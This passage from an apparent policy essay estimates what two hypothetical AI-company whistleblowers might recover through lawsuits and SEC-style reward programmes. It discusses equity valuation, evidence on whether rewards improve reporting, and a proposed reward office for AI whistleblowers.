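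Some verdicts are much larger. Proskauer's *Extra-Large California Jury Verdicts in Employment Cases* (2025) lists $46.9 million for a dermatologist who said a medical association forced her out after she tried to reinstate a whistleblower. Proskauer, a law firm that represents employers, picked these cases because they are extreme. Winning a verdict also doesn't guarantee payment, as Murray found.

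### Valuing unvested shares in a private company

For A, the equity matters far more than the wages, and there is some precedent for including lost equity in damages. In *Greene v. Safeway Stores* (2000), an age-discrimination case, a federal appeals court allowed a dismissed executive to recover the gains he would have made on stock options if he had kept his job. But Safeway was a listed company, so its share price was public. No published ruling appears to settle how to value unvested shares for a whistleblower from a private AI developer.

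A court would have to decide what the shares were worth and on which date. The evidence might include the share price in a funding round or tender offer, or the valuation the company uses for tax, and these figures can differ widely. Anthropic's share price more than tripled between its April 2026 tender offer and late November, so unvested shares worth $3 million at the first price would have been worth about $9.5 million at the second. An employee would argue for the later price because the shares would have sold for that much. The company would reply that nobody could have known the later price on the day of the dismissal.

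The court would also ask how long A would have stayed. If the jury thinks A would have stayed two more years, A has lost $2 million of the $3 million. If A's new employer granted shares worth half as much, the loss falls to $1 million. The placeholder award of $1 million is plausible for a strong claim, but only if the court is willing to value the shares at all. A would need an expert witness, and should keep every document showing what the company told staff about the value of their equity.

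### The SEC's reward programme

The SEC pays people 10–30% of the money collected when their original information leads to a successful enforcement action with sanctions of more than $1 million. If someone reports inside the company first and goes to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats the information as if it had arrived on the date of the internal report, so they need not lose the reward by trying the internal channel. Whistleblowers can remain anonymous if a lawyer submits the information for them.

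The SEC awarded about $564 million to 108 whistleblowers in the year to September 2021, a record at the time (SEC, 2022). The average was $5.2 million, but two awards of more than $100 million each made up about 40% of the total. In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 people. Payment seems reliable once the SEC has ordered it. The SEC's inspector general checked a sample from 2021 and found that the whistleblowers had received the amounts ordered.

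Very few tips earn a reward. The SEC received roughly 12,200 tips in fiscal 2021, more than 100 for every person it paid. The odds for a good tip are hard to calculate because many tips are worthless and rewards usually come years after the tip. A tip from an engineer with first-hand knowledge should have a better chance than average, but agency staff still have to notice it. Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog*, written by lawyers who represent employees, warns that the agencies with reward programmes recently cut their staff by 17–25%.

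The SEC doesn't pay rewards for warnings that only say a model is dangerous, because it can impose sanctions only for violations of securities law. If the SEC fined A's company $20 million for misleading investors about its monitoring, A could receive $2–6 million, enough to replace much of the unvested equity. If the chance of such a fine were 1%, A's expected reward would be $20,000–60,000.

### Whether rewards produce better reports

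Most of the evidence comes from False Claims Act lawsuits, in which the whistleblower keeps a share of the money recovered. Dey and colleagues studied appeals court decisions that made these lawsuits more rewarding for whistleblowers. After those decisions, people filed more lawsuits. The government also joined a larger share of them and more settled, which suggests that the extra lawsuits weren't mostly frivolous.

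Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The Act often applies in health care because the government pays many of the bills, but health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Critics object that rewards corrupt the motive for reporting. An engineer who expects a payment might exaggerate, or let a small violation grow into an expensive one before reporting it, and colleagues might stop sharing doubts with someone who could report them for money. In an experiment published in 2010, Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel asked more than 2,000 people in the United States how they would react to misconduct at work. Small rewards could make people less willing to report something they already thought was seriously wrong, perhaps because the payment made reporting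 seem like a transaction rather than a moral act. British financial regulators rejected rewards in 2014, partly because they saw no evidence that the American programmes produced more or better information.

Later evidence is more favourable to rewards. In a laboratory experiment published in 2020, Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo found that payments made people more likely to report without seriously weakening their other motives. Beri and Baker also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who stood to receive 15–25% of the money recovered but named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons for reporting. Whistleblowers have an obvious incentive to give those reasons. But whatever the engineer's motives, a regulator can check whether the monitoring fails, so the objection seems a better reason to screen tips carefully than to refuse to pay for them.

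### A reward programme for AI

Beri and Baker propose a government office that would pay AI whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanction resulting from their tip, as the SEC does. It would accept anonymous tips, advise people who aren't sure whether they have seen a violation, and employ enough staff to sort good tips from bad ones.

A share of a fine is worth little if the fine is small. SB 53 caps penalties for breaking its safety duties at $1 million per violation, so a 30% reward for one violation would be at most $300,000, a tenth of the value of A's unvested shares. If California copied the SEC's rule that sanctions must exceed $1 million, a single violation could never qualify for a reward.

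There would also have to be a rule that the company had broken. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a regulator's approval before training or deploying them. It names unauthorised internal use as one of the main ways companies might evade this requirement, and recommends stronger whistleblower protections. Under such a system, A could report a clear offence, and a reward programme would have fines from which to pay rewards.

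Even then, the most valuable reports might earn the least. If A's warning leads the company to repair the monitoring next week, there may be no accident, no fine and therefore no reward. A fixed payment for credible warnings would avoid this problem, as would a fund that replaced lost salary and equity. A fund would probably also persuade more people like A and B to report. If A had a 5% chance of a reward, the reward would have to be about $26 million to balance an expected loss of $1.28 million, and B couldn't rely on a 5% chance of a reward to pay the rent.

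### What A and B could expect to recover

The calculation multiplies the chance of payment by the award, subtracts the lawyer's 40% share, and reduces the result by 7% for each year of waiting. It leaves out tax, as well as other case expenses, which the loss formula already includes in legal costs. All the inputs are guesses. B's chances are lower because B may depend entirely on the contractor statutes and would find it harder to prove that the company knew who made an anonymous report.

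| | Chance of payment | Award | Average after the lawyer's share | Wait | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cautious | 10% | $500,000 | $30,000 | 6 years | $20,000 |
| A, middle | 25% | $1 million | $150,000 | 3 years | $122,000 |
| A, hopeful | 40% | $2.5 million | $600,000 | 2 years | $524,000 |
| B, cautious | 5% | $250,000 | $7,500 | 6 years | $5,000 |
| B, middle | 15% | $500,000 | $45,000 | 3 years | $37,000 |
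| B, hopeful | 30% | $1.2 million | $216,000 | 2 years | $189,000 |

These figures apply once the company has dismissed the employee. With the original placeholder values, A has a 40% chance of dismissal, so the middle estimate reduces A's expected loss by $49,000 instead of the $100,000 used earlier. This raises the expected loss from $1.28 million to about $1.33 million. In the middle case, a lawsuit is worth about 4% of the value of A's unvested shares and 2% of B's.

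If A had to wait as long as Murray did, the delay alone would reduce the present value of a $1 million award to about $388,000, before subtracting the lawyer's share.

An early settlement may therefore be worth more than it seems. If the lawyer also takes 40% of a settlement, an immediate offer of $204,000 is worth as much to A as the middle estimate for the whole lawsuit. A has ten months of cash left, so it might be sensible to accept less. The three months' pay in the earlier severance example, $87,500, would still be too little.
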